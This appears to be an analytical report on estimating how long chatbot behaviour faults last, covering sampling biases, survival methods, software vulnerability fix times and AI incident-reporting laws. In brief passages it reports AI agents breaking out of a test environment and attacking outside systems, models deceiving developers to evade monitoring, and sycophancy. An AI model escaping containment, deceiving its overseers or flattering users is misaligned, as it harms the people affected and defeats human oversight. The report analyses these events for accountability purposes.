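Anthropic could go back through these tests because it had run them itself. Conversations in a public product are harder to search, and Anthropic said in its 2025 post-mortem that privacy rules were one reason its engineers were slow to find the bugs in Claude. A similar one-off failure in a public chatbot would be at least as easy to miss, and if the developer never looked for it, there would be no date to compare.

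## How far could selection distort the typical interval?

Selection can make faults appear to last about a quarter as long as they do, or nearly twice as long, depending on how people find them. These figures come from an invented population of 200 faults. Of these, 100 are obvious, like Grok's extremist posts, and last 3 days each. The other 100 are subtle, like slightly worse answers to one kind of question, and last 90 days each. The average fault lasts (100 × 3 + 100 × 90) / 200 = 46.5 days.

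### When people miss the quiet faults

If people notice 90 of the loud faults and 10 of the quiet ones, the noticed faults last (90 × 3 + 10 × 90) / 100 = 11.7 days on average, about a quarter of the true mean. The median is distorted even more, because it is 3 days for the noticed faults although half of all faults last 90 days.

In general, if people notice a fault of duration *t* with probability *p*, the noticed faults have an average duration of

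Σ*pt* / Σ*p*

where Σ means adding up over all faults.

Missing many faults does not by itself distort the average. If people noticed only 10 loud faults and 10 quiet ones, the average would still be 46.5 days. It is distorted when the chance of noticing a fault is related to how long the fault lasts, and the distortion can go in either direction. If the loud faults lasted 90 days and the quiet ones 3, the noticed sample would average 81.3 days, far above the true average of 46.5.

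Quiet faults probably do last longer in practice, since a developer cannot deliberately fix something it has not noticed. But a long-lasting fault also gives people more days in which to notice it. For people to notice 90 percent of the 3-day loud faults and only 10 percent of the 90-day quiet ones, the chance of noticing a fault on any given day must be 54 percent for a loud one and about 0.12 percent for a quiet one, some 460 times lower. If quiet faults were only 50 times harder to notice, people would find 62 percent of them, and the average would be 38.5 days, not far below the true average. The error is severe only if people have almost no chance of noticing a quiet fault on a given day.

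Anyone who knew the chance *p* of noticing each kind of fault could correct the error by counting each noticed fault as 1/*p* faults. The 10 quiet faults would then count as 100, and so would the 90 loud ones, which restores the average of 46.5 days. The result depends heavily on the chance for quiet faults. If people noticed 5 percent of them instead of 10, the same 10 faults would count as 200 and the average would be 61 days. It is impossible to tell from the noticed faults alone which average is right.

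### Checking on a single day

Complaints tend to reveal loud faults, while a scheduled test is more likely to find long-lasting ones because they are present on more days. This is called length-biased sampling. Suppose one loud fault lasting 3 days and one quiet fault lasting 90 days begin every day. An auditor who tests every chatbot on a single day and finds every active fault will find 3 loud faults and 90 quiet ones, with an average duration of (3 × 3 + 90 × 90) / 93 = 87.2 days.

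The general formula is Σ*t*² / Σ*t*. One factor of *t* reflects how many days the fault was there to be found, and the other is the duration itself. Knight, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, give an equivalent version:

average found on one day = *μ*(1 + CV²)

Here *μ* is the true average and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by that average. The error disappears if all faults last equally long and grows as durations vary more. In the invented population, CV² is about 0.88, so the one-day average is about 1.88 times the true one.

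The same error occurs outside software. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of asking students in a cafeteria how many people sat at their table. Twenty percent of the students ate alone, 30 percent sat at tables of two, 30 percent at tables of three and 20 percent at tables of four. A table of four can be reported four times, so each answer has to be weighted by one over the table's size. After that correction, 40 percent of tables had one person and 10 percent had four.

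Faults can also leave the pool because they are easy to notice. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes a medical example. People with a hidden disease who develop symptoms seek treatment and are no longer eligible for a study of hidden cases, so the study is more likely to include people with long symptom-free periods. Similarly, users would complain about a conspicuous chatbot fault, and the developer might remove it before the auditor's test.

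The auditor can also only measure how long each active fault has lasted by the day of the test, which is half its full duration on average. This halves the 87.2 days to 43.6, which is close to the true 46.5 only because two large errors nearly cancel. Knight and colleagues show that the errors cancel exactly when durations follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a fault's chance of ending on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has lasted.

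The errors did not cancel in Knight and colleagues' own field. An earlier review of surveys estimated that people in Africa who sell sex do so for 5.5 years on average. One of its methods doubled the durations people reported, which corrects for unfinished careers but not for length bias. Knight and colleagues reanalyzed the same surveys with both corrections and got an average of 2.1 years.

The table compares different ways of sampling the invented faults.

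| Which faults are in the sample | Average duration in days |
|---|---|
| All of them | 46.5 |
| Those that people notice (90% of loud, 10% of quiet) | 11.7 |
| Those that a one-day test every 30 days would catch | 82.1 |
| Those active on one day, measured to their eventual end | 87.2 |
| Those active on one day, measured to that day | 43.6 |
| Those active on one day that people noticed at the start | 69.9 |

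The last figure would apply to a status page that listed every known open fault. It is too high because long faults are more likely to appear on such a page, but it is below 87.2 because people missed most of the quiet faults.

These one-day calculations assume that faults begin at a steady rate, a condition that *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* calls stationarity. Chatbot faults probably don't, since they tend to arrive with new releases. An auditor who tested products the day after a wave of releases would find unusually many short faults that had just begun.

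### Why recent faults look quicker

Long-lasting cases can also be missing, if a study ends before anyone has had time to find them. This is truncation: a case is absent from the sample because its duration kept it from being observed. Suppose the time from a fault's deployment to its discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share of faults that people have found by day *t* is then

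*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/60)

People have found 39 percent of the faults that developers deployed 30 days ago, taking about 14 days on average. The other 61 percent are missing from the data. People have had more time to find older faults.

| Days since deployment | Share found so far | Average days to discovery, among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 14 |
| 60 | 63% | 25 |
| 180 | 95% | 51 |
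| 365 | 99.8% | 59 |

A chart of these averages by deployment date would show discovery speeding up about fourfold over the past year, although nothing had changed.

Epidemiologists face this problem in every outbreak. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Anyone in the sample whose symptoms began on March 31 must have died in under 5 days, so the disease would appear to kill recent patients faster. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that COVID-19 took 3.49 days on average to cause symptoms, or 4.69 days after correction for truncation. The correction raised the implied quarantine needed to catch 99 percent of cases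 from 10 days to 14.

When cases are increasing, recent ones make up a larger share of any sample. If the number of new faults doubled every 60 days and faults took an average of 60 days to find, the faults found on any given day would have taken an average of only 35 days. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. They advise against correcting for both this bias and truncation early in an outbreak, because the combined correction can overshoot.

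In the comparison of 17 faults, the three in Claude Code from 2026 lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, while Google took 209 days to correct Gemini's pictures in 2024. The recent faults may be shorter because people haven't yet discovered the slow ones, not because developers are getting faster. The most recent of the 17 faults began on April 16, 2026, 233 days before December 5. If the mean time to discovery were 60 days, people would by now have found 98 percent of the faults from that date, and truncation would hardly matter. If it were a year, they would have found only 47 percent, and most of the slowest faults of 2026 would still be unknown.

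### Correcting for late reports

The standard correction compares each fault only with others that people have had equally long to find. Suppose developers deployed 100 faults 60 days ago and another 100 30 days ago, and faults in both groups take a mean of 60 days to find. People found 39 faults in each group within 30 days of deployment, and 24 more in the older group over the next 30.

Of the 102 faults found so far, 78 (76 percent) were found within 30 days of deployment. That share is too high because the newer faults have not been deployed long enough for any to be found later than that. Among the older faults, which could have been found in either the first 30 days or the next 30, the share found in the first 30 is 39 of 63 (62 percent). Seaman and colleagues describe a general version of this calculation, which makes the same comparison for every possible delay and multiplies the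 results together.

The true share is 39 percent. The correction cannot recover that figure, because 37 of the older faults are still undiscovered and so are not in the data. Seaman and colleagues prove that one can determine only *F*(*t*) / *F*(*c*) from such data, where *c* is the longest time anyone has had to find a case, and not the share of cases that take longer than *c*.

Fitting a smooth curve and extending it beyond *c* gives an estimate, but a good fit is not evidence that the extension is right. Seaman and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 deaths might fall into two groups, with some patients kept alive on ventilators for far longer than the rest. Chatbot faults that attract little attention could form a similar late group, and a curve fitted to the more conspicuous faults would not reveal them.

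Abraham and colleagues applied these epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database. They used a technique called nowcasting, which in this case meant using a curve to estimate how many recent incidents had yet to be recorded. Their curve for self-driving cars implies that about 59 percent of eventual reports arrive within 30 days and 82 percent within 180. If the database held three such incidents from a month ago, it would therefore eventually hold about five.

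California provides an independent check on the database because it requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Shifting the database's counts by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was not statistically significant, so late reporting cannot explain most of the mismatch.

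The database's incident count sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the number of collisions. After the self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost none, but the number of incidents in the database rose because the suspension was in the news. Correcting for reporting delays can add incidents that journalists will report late, but not those they will never report.

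### Faults that have not ended

Several of the 17 faults in the comparison have no known end, a problem called censoring. Ten have usable dates for both onset and durable correction. Using the longest figure where sources give a range, these ten lasted 4, 4, 5, 7, 8, 15, 18, 34, 44 and 209 days.

Four more faults have only a minimum duration: 58 days for GPT-4's laziness, 114 for Bing Chat, 150 for the goblins and 176 for GPT-4o's tendency to flatter. Bing Chat's minimum runs from the opening of the preview to June 1, 2023, when Microsoft was still limiting the length of conversations. The remaining three faults, all Grok's, have no usable interval.

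The simplest approach, dropping the four unfinished cases, gives an average of 35 days for the other ten but excludes four of the five longest faults. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same mistake with patients who were still in the hospital. Leaving them out turns censoring into truncation, so short stays are overrepresented. Counting the four cases at their minimum durations raises the average for all 14 to 60 days, which is still too low because each of the four lasted at least that long.

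The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses the unfinished cases for as long as their minimum durations allow. It estimates the share of faults still uncorrected after *t* days as

*S*(*t*) = Π(1 − *d* / *n*)

where Π means multiplying together one term for every day up to *t* on which a fault ended, *d* is the number that ended that day and *n* is the number still under observation just before. An unfinished case counts in *n* until its minimum duration runs out and then drops out without counting as an end.

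*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten hospital patients. One dies on day 80, which leaves 9/10 alive. One of the remaining nine dies on day 120, and then another drops out of the study. The next death comes on day 180, when seven patients are under observation, so the estimated share still alive is 9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7, or about 69 percent. The patient who dropped out is counted among those at risk for the first two deaths, which lowers the estimated death rate, but not for the third.

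Applied to the 14 chatbot faults, the method gives a much longer average than the other approaches.

| Treatment of the four unfinished cases | Average in days | Median in days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35 | 11.5 |
| Count them as ended at their minimum duration | 60 | 26 |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 85 | Between 18 and 34 |

The 85-day average depends heavily on one case. Only Gemini's pictures remain under observation after day 176, so the estimate assumes that every fault still uncorrected at that point was corrected when Gemini's was, on day 209. If Google had taken 400 days, the average would be 153. The median would not change, because developers corrected half of the 14 faults within 18 days and the other half lasted at least 34 days.

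The method also makes assumptions that these cases probably violate. D'Arrigo and colleagues explain that it assumes an unfinished case has the same future chance of ending as the other cases still open. Removing the goblins depended on training a new model, so they would probably last longer than a fault that needed only a settings change. The method assumes that cases from different years behave alike, and it needs exact dates, which developers often do not publish.

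### Estimating how many faults are missing

None of these corrections can add a fault that nobody ever recorded. One way to estimate the number of missing faults is to compare two databases. If database A holds *a* faults, database B holds *b* and they share *m*, and if the two find faults independently, then B should hold the same fraction of A's faults as it does of all faults. The total is therefore

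*N* = *ab* / *m*

Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals in one catch, then count how many marked ones appear in a second.

The estimate is too low when both databases rely on the same news. Suppose journalists report the 100 noticed faults in the invented population, and each database independently records half of them. Each database then holds 50 faults, about 25 appear in both, and the formula gives 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. The true total is 200, but the other 100 faults never made the news and so could not enter either database. The average duration in each database would still be about 11.7 days.

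The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. This increases the overlap between them and lowers any estimate of total incidents based on that overlap. Allmendinger and colleagues add that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Incidents involving those companies are more likely to appear in both databases, which lowers the estimate further. If two databases specialized in different kinds of fault, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

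Comparing a news database with a collection of users' own posts, such as the one Shaffer Shane and colleagues built from X, would help somewhat. But the two sources would not be independent, because journalists find stories on X, as they did with Gemini's pictures.

### Bounds on the missing cases

Another approach is to assume a range for the missing share and work out the most extreme results it allows. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes this for AI incident data, using bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed. The paper explains in general terms that the bounds widen as the unreported share grows, and the same idea can be applied to the 17 faults.

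Developers corrected seven of the 17 faults in the comparison within four weeks and took longer to correct another seven. The three Grok faults without a usable interval could belong to either group, so the share corrected within four weeks is between 7/17 (41 percent) and 10/17 (59 percent).

Now suppose that a fraction *ρ* of all faults is missing from the comparison. At one extreme, none of the missing faults ended within four weeks, and at the other all of them did. The true share lies between

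(1 − *ρ*) × 7/17 and (1 − *ρ*) × 10/17 + *ρ*

| Share of all faults missing | Lowest possible share corrected within four weeks | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 59% |
| 10% | 37% | 63% |
| 25% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 90% | 4% | 96% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. If half of all faults were missing, the missing half would be only 17 faults. The search of X alone found 698 possible incidents, though many may share a cause. If more than half of the faults are missing, the median interval could be almost any length, because the missing intervals could all be shorter or all longer than the known ones.

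Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. A range of a few hours to a year for the median exceeds that limit.

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias affects every year equally. If so, 2023 could be compared with 2026 even if most faults were missing from both years. But the bias may not be constant. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that generative-AI incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. They think AI has become more reliable per use, but they also suspect that underreporting has grown, since journalists lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine.

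A change of that kind would distort the trend in durations. If people used to notice 20 percent of the quiet faults in the invented population and now notice 10 percent, the average duration among noticed faults falls from 18.8 to 11.7 days. Developers would appear to take 38 percent less time, even though they corrected nothing sooner.

The bounds narrow if one assumes that the missing faults are no more likely than the known ones to end within four weeks. In that case, at most 59 percent of all faults end within four weeks, however many are missing. The assumption is plausible for faults that persist because nobody has complained. It would be wrong if most missing faults were brief ones that a routine update happened to remove before anyone noticed. The 17 known faults cannot show which kind is more common among the missing ones.

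## How do reporting laws and software security measure the same gap?

In every year from 2016 to 2026, software companies took a median of 96 to 119 days to fix the vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can exploit) that one large program reported to them. Security researchers routinely record the dates for such flaws. Lawmakers have begun to set time limits for AI developers, but those limits cover a different interval.

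### A decade of dated fixes

The figure comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing the search for vulnerabilities. The study samples 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that collects flaws from independent researchers and reports them privately to the company responsible. Each advisory gives the dates of the private report and of public release. The median time between them was 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the high may be due to chance.

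From 2020 to 2023, Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome browser flaws reported from outside the company. The median was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the fix took 16 to 26 days.

These intervals barely changed even though published vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The median may miss some slowing because it does not yet include the slowest fixes from this surge.

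Chatbot developers look fast by comparison. The estimated median for the 14 chatbot faults with a usable interval was between 18 and 34 days, even though that interval starts at the onset of the fault and the security figures start only when someone reports the flaw. But software companies can usually take longer to fix a privately reported flaw, because few people know about it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders independently rediscover only about 5.7 percent of such flaws each year. A chatbot fault is often public before the developer hears of it. Many software companies also have to repair copies on their customers' machines, while a chatbot's developer changes only its own servers.

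### Why security records have fewer gaps

In software security, someone outside the company records when each case starts. When a researcher reports a vulnerability to the Zero Day Initiative, the report creates a record that the company cannot later change, and the Initiative publishes it. For nine of the 17 chatbot faults, the developer is the only source for the onset date.

A deadline also gives each case an end date, because the details become public even if the company does nothing. Researchers commonly give a company 90 days to release a fix before publishing, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120. The yearly medians are just under 120 days, which suggests that many companies work toward the deadline rather than as fast as they can. If so, the medians partly reflect the Initiative's rules.

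The records seldom show when a flaw began, because that requires knowing which release introduced it. Lbath and colleagues could identify that release for most flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, but for only 2 to 3 percent of flaws elsewhere. Some severe flaws had been in the code for ten years or more, so a fix made 100 days after the report may have come a decade after the flaw began.

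The medians also count only flaws that companies fixed, so they are too short, just as a chatbot median is when it leaves out unfinished cases.

The share of flaws that never get fixed can be large, depending on how they are reported. Google's Project Zero, a team that investigates each flaw closely, reported 376 flaws between 2019 and 2021, and companies fixed 351 of them (93 percent). Anthropic sent 3,216 AI-found flaws directly to the people who maintain outside software, and by November 2026 they had fixed 165 (5 percent). Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, and the two programs differ in the severity and age of the flaws they report, so the reporting method does not explain the whole difference. But readers could learn little about the other 3,051 flaws from a median fix time based on the 165 fixes.

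### Testing whether a fix worked

Vulnerabilities are easier to close because researchers can usually demonstrate them with a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw. An engineer runs it before and after the repair, and if it still triggers the flaw, the repair has failed. A patch can pass this test by blocking one input while leaving the underlying cause in place. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

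A chatbot can answer a question badly once and well the next time. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the chance of seeing none in *n* test answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. If a fault used to appear in one answer in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean answers to be reasonably sure that its rate has fallen, and about 30,000 to show that the rate is now below one in 10,000.

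A test of a fix has to use the kinds of requests that caused the trouble, and someone has to recognize the fault in the answers. After X's restrictions in January 2026, Grok's account ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards, so a test that used only the word "bikini" would have counted the problem as fixed.

Some faults are an excess of behavior that is acceptable in moderation. A chatbot should mention goblins when a user asks for a fairy tale, and it should sometimes agree with people. OpenAI could report a lower flattery score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, but no particular score shows that the fault is fixed. Anthropic's routing bug is closer to a software vulnerability, because engineers could check directly whether requests reached the right servers.

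### When the legal clocks start

The laws measure how soon a developer tells an authority about a serious event. The table gives their position on December 5, 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably little effect before December 2, 2027 |
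| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, with no exact starting point | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

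High-risk systems under the EU law include tools for decisions such as hiring and credit. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that providers of these systems report incidents under Article 73 to national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the article's start date. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the new date for those on its main list of uses is December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until the rules apply, few if any providers are likely to have incidents to report.

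Both American laws apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and in that case the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

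The governor of New York signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is stricter than California's law because its time limit is a fifth as long and can start as soon as the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. In California, a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ended.

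All of these clocks start when the company learns of the problem, a date outsiders can almost never find out, so they don't count the time before anyone notices. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip 81 days after the model sent it, and a clock that starts at discovery would leave out however many of those days passed before staff found the tip.

The reporting period ends when the authority receives the report, even if the fault continues. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists timely corrective measures among the purposes of EU reporting, but Article 73 doesn't set a number of days for taking them. In California and New York, the report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither state's law requires the date of containment or correction. New York's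 office may consider asking for "post-critical safety incident information," which could include that date.

The Grok image edits show that reporting deadlines may have little to do with how fast a developer makes a repair. If the reporting period had started on January 2, 2026, when the French government called the images illegal, New York's 72 hours would have ended on January 5, the day Ofcom contacted X without any such report. California's 15 days would have ended on January 17, three days after X announced its wider restriction.

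Researchers will also see little of what developers report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially, and California and New York both exempt developers' reports from public-records requests. California's first annual summary for the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary will follow a year later and contain only anonymized totals.

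### Which chatbot incidents would count

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. One of four things has to happen:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm. The law limits this to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evaded control.
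- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The EU definition of a serious incident is much broader. It covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, except that the OECD does not require harm to health or property to be serious.

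No authority appears to have applied these definitions to the 17 faults in the comparison. The table shows how the definitions would most likely apply, ignoring when the laws took effect.

| Faults | California and New York | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's image edits | No | Probably, as a breach of fundamental-rights rules |
| GPT-4o's tendency to flatter and its April update | Very unlikely | Possibly, if the model contributed to deaths or serious harm to health |
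| Grok's undressing replies and extremist posts | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental-rights rules |
| Bing Chat's hostility, Gemini's pictures, Grok's "white genocide" replies and its protection of Musk and Trump | No | Unlikely |
| GPT-4's "lazy" answers, the goblin metaphors and the six faults in Claude and Claude Code | No | No |

GPT-4o is the only arguable case under the American laws, because families have sued over suicides. Neither law defines "loss of control," but OpenAI could always change or withdraw the model, and did both. A death that follows months of conversation also does not easily fit a definition based on a single catastrophic event.

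Even a serious incident under the EU definition may not have to be reported. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is usually not one. Article 55 would cover Grok's image edits only if the model that makes them counts as one of the most powerful general-purpose models, and an image generator may not.

The American definition also did not cover an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, calls this omission a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own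 cybersecurity incidents*. A stronger law might cover such attacks, but it would probably still not cover flattery or weak answers.

### Recording behavior faults the same way

An independent organization could keep a register of chatbot faults, much as the Zero Day Initiative does for software vulnerabilities. It would record when someone reported a fault, when the developer replied, when it contained or corrected the fault, and whether the case was still open. Such a register would have permanently recorded the date of Deepa Gupta's 2022 complaint about Microsoft's chatbot and shown the lack of progress on it.

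Researchers would no longer need a post-mortem to know when each case started, and open cases would stay in the count. News-based databases don't reliably record start dates or open cases. Users already produce usable evidence when they share conversations through a chatbot's own public link, because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, nobody can doctor these the way they can a screenshot.

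Ezell and colleagues make a broader case for incident reporting by pointing to aviation, where investigators can find patterns across many formally reported accidents and near misses. They recommend that developers log an AI agent's actions and give investigators the logs on request. These logs would help establish causes as well as dates, but logs of private conversations are sensitive, and the public databases mostly lack them.

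Over-reporting is the most obvious drawback. The open-source project curl, a widely used data transfer tool, confirmed only about 5 percent of the vulnerability reports it received in 2025. Better tools may improve reports, since curl's maintainer was describing many high-quality ones by October 2026. But chatbots have far more users than curl has bug hunters. Roughly 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had filed a report each week, the register would have received 5,000 reports a week, of which only 250 would have been valid at curl's rate.

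The register could accept only faults that other people can reproduce, as security programs that require proof do. That rule would remove most of the noise, but it would also have kept out faults like Anthropic's routing bug, which only some users saw.

Disputes about what counts as a fault would be harder to settle for model behavior than for software security. Software companies also reject reports, but a working attack usually ends the dispute. Anthropic at first defended Claude Code's lower effort setting, Musk defended Grok's image edits, and some users wanted back the warmth in GPT-4o that others considered dangerous.

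The register could record the date on which a developer called the behavior intentional, and any later change of position, without deciding who was right. Claude Code's entry would have shown a defense of the setting on April 6, 2026, and a reversal on April 7. Such an entry takes little work and lets outsiders see how long a company defended a behavior before changing it.

A fixed deadline for correction would be riskier. A developer could meet a 90-day deadline by adding an instruction to the system prompt, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and the case would be marked closed in the register while the tendency remained in the weights. Pressure to act fast can also produce new faults, such as the coldness that appeared when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first. A deadline for a public answer would avoid most of these problems, because a developer can say within days whether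 it considers a behavior a fault, even if the repair has to wait for the next model.
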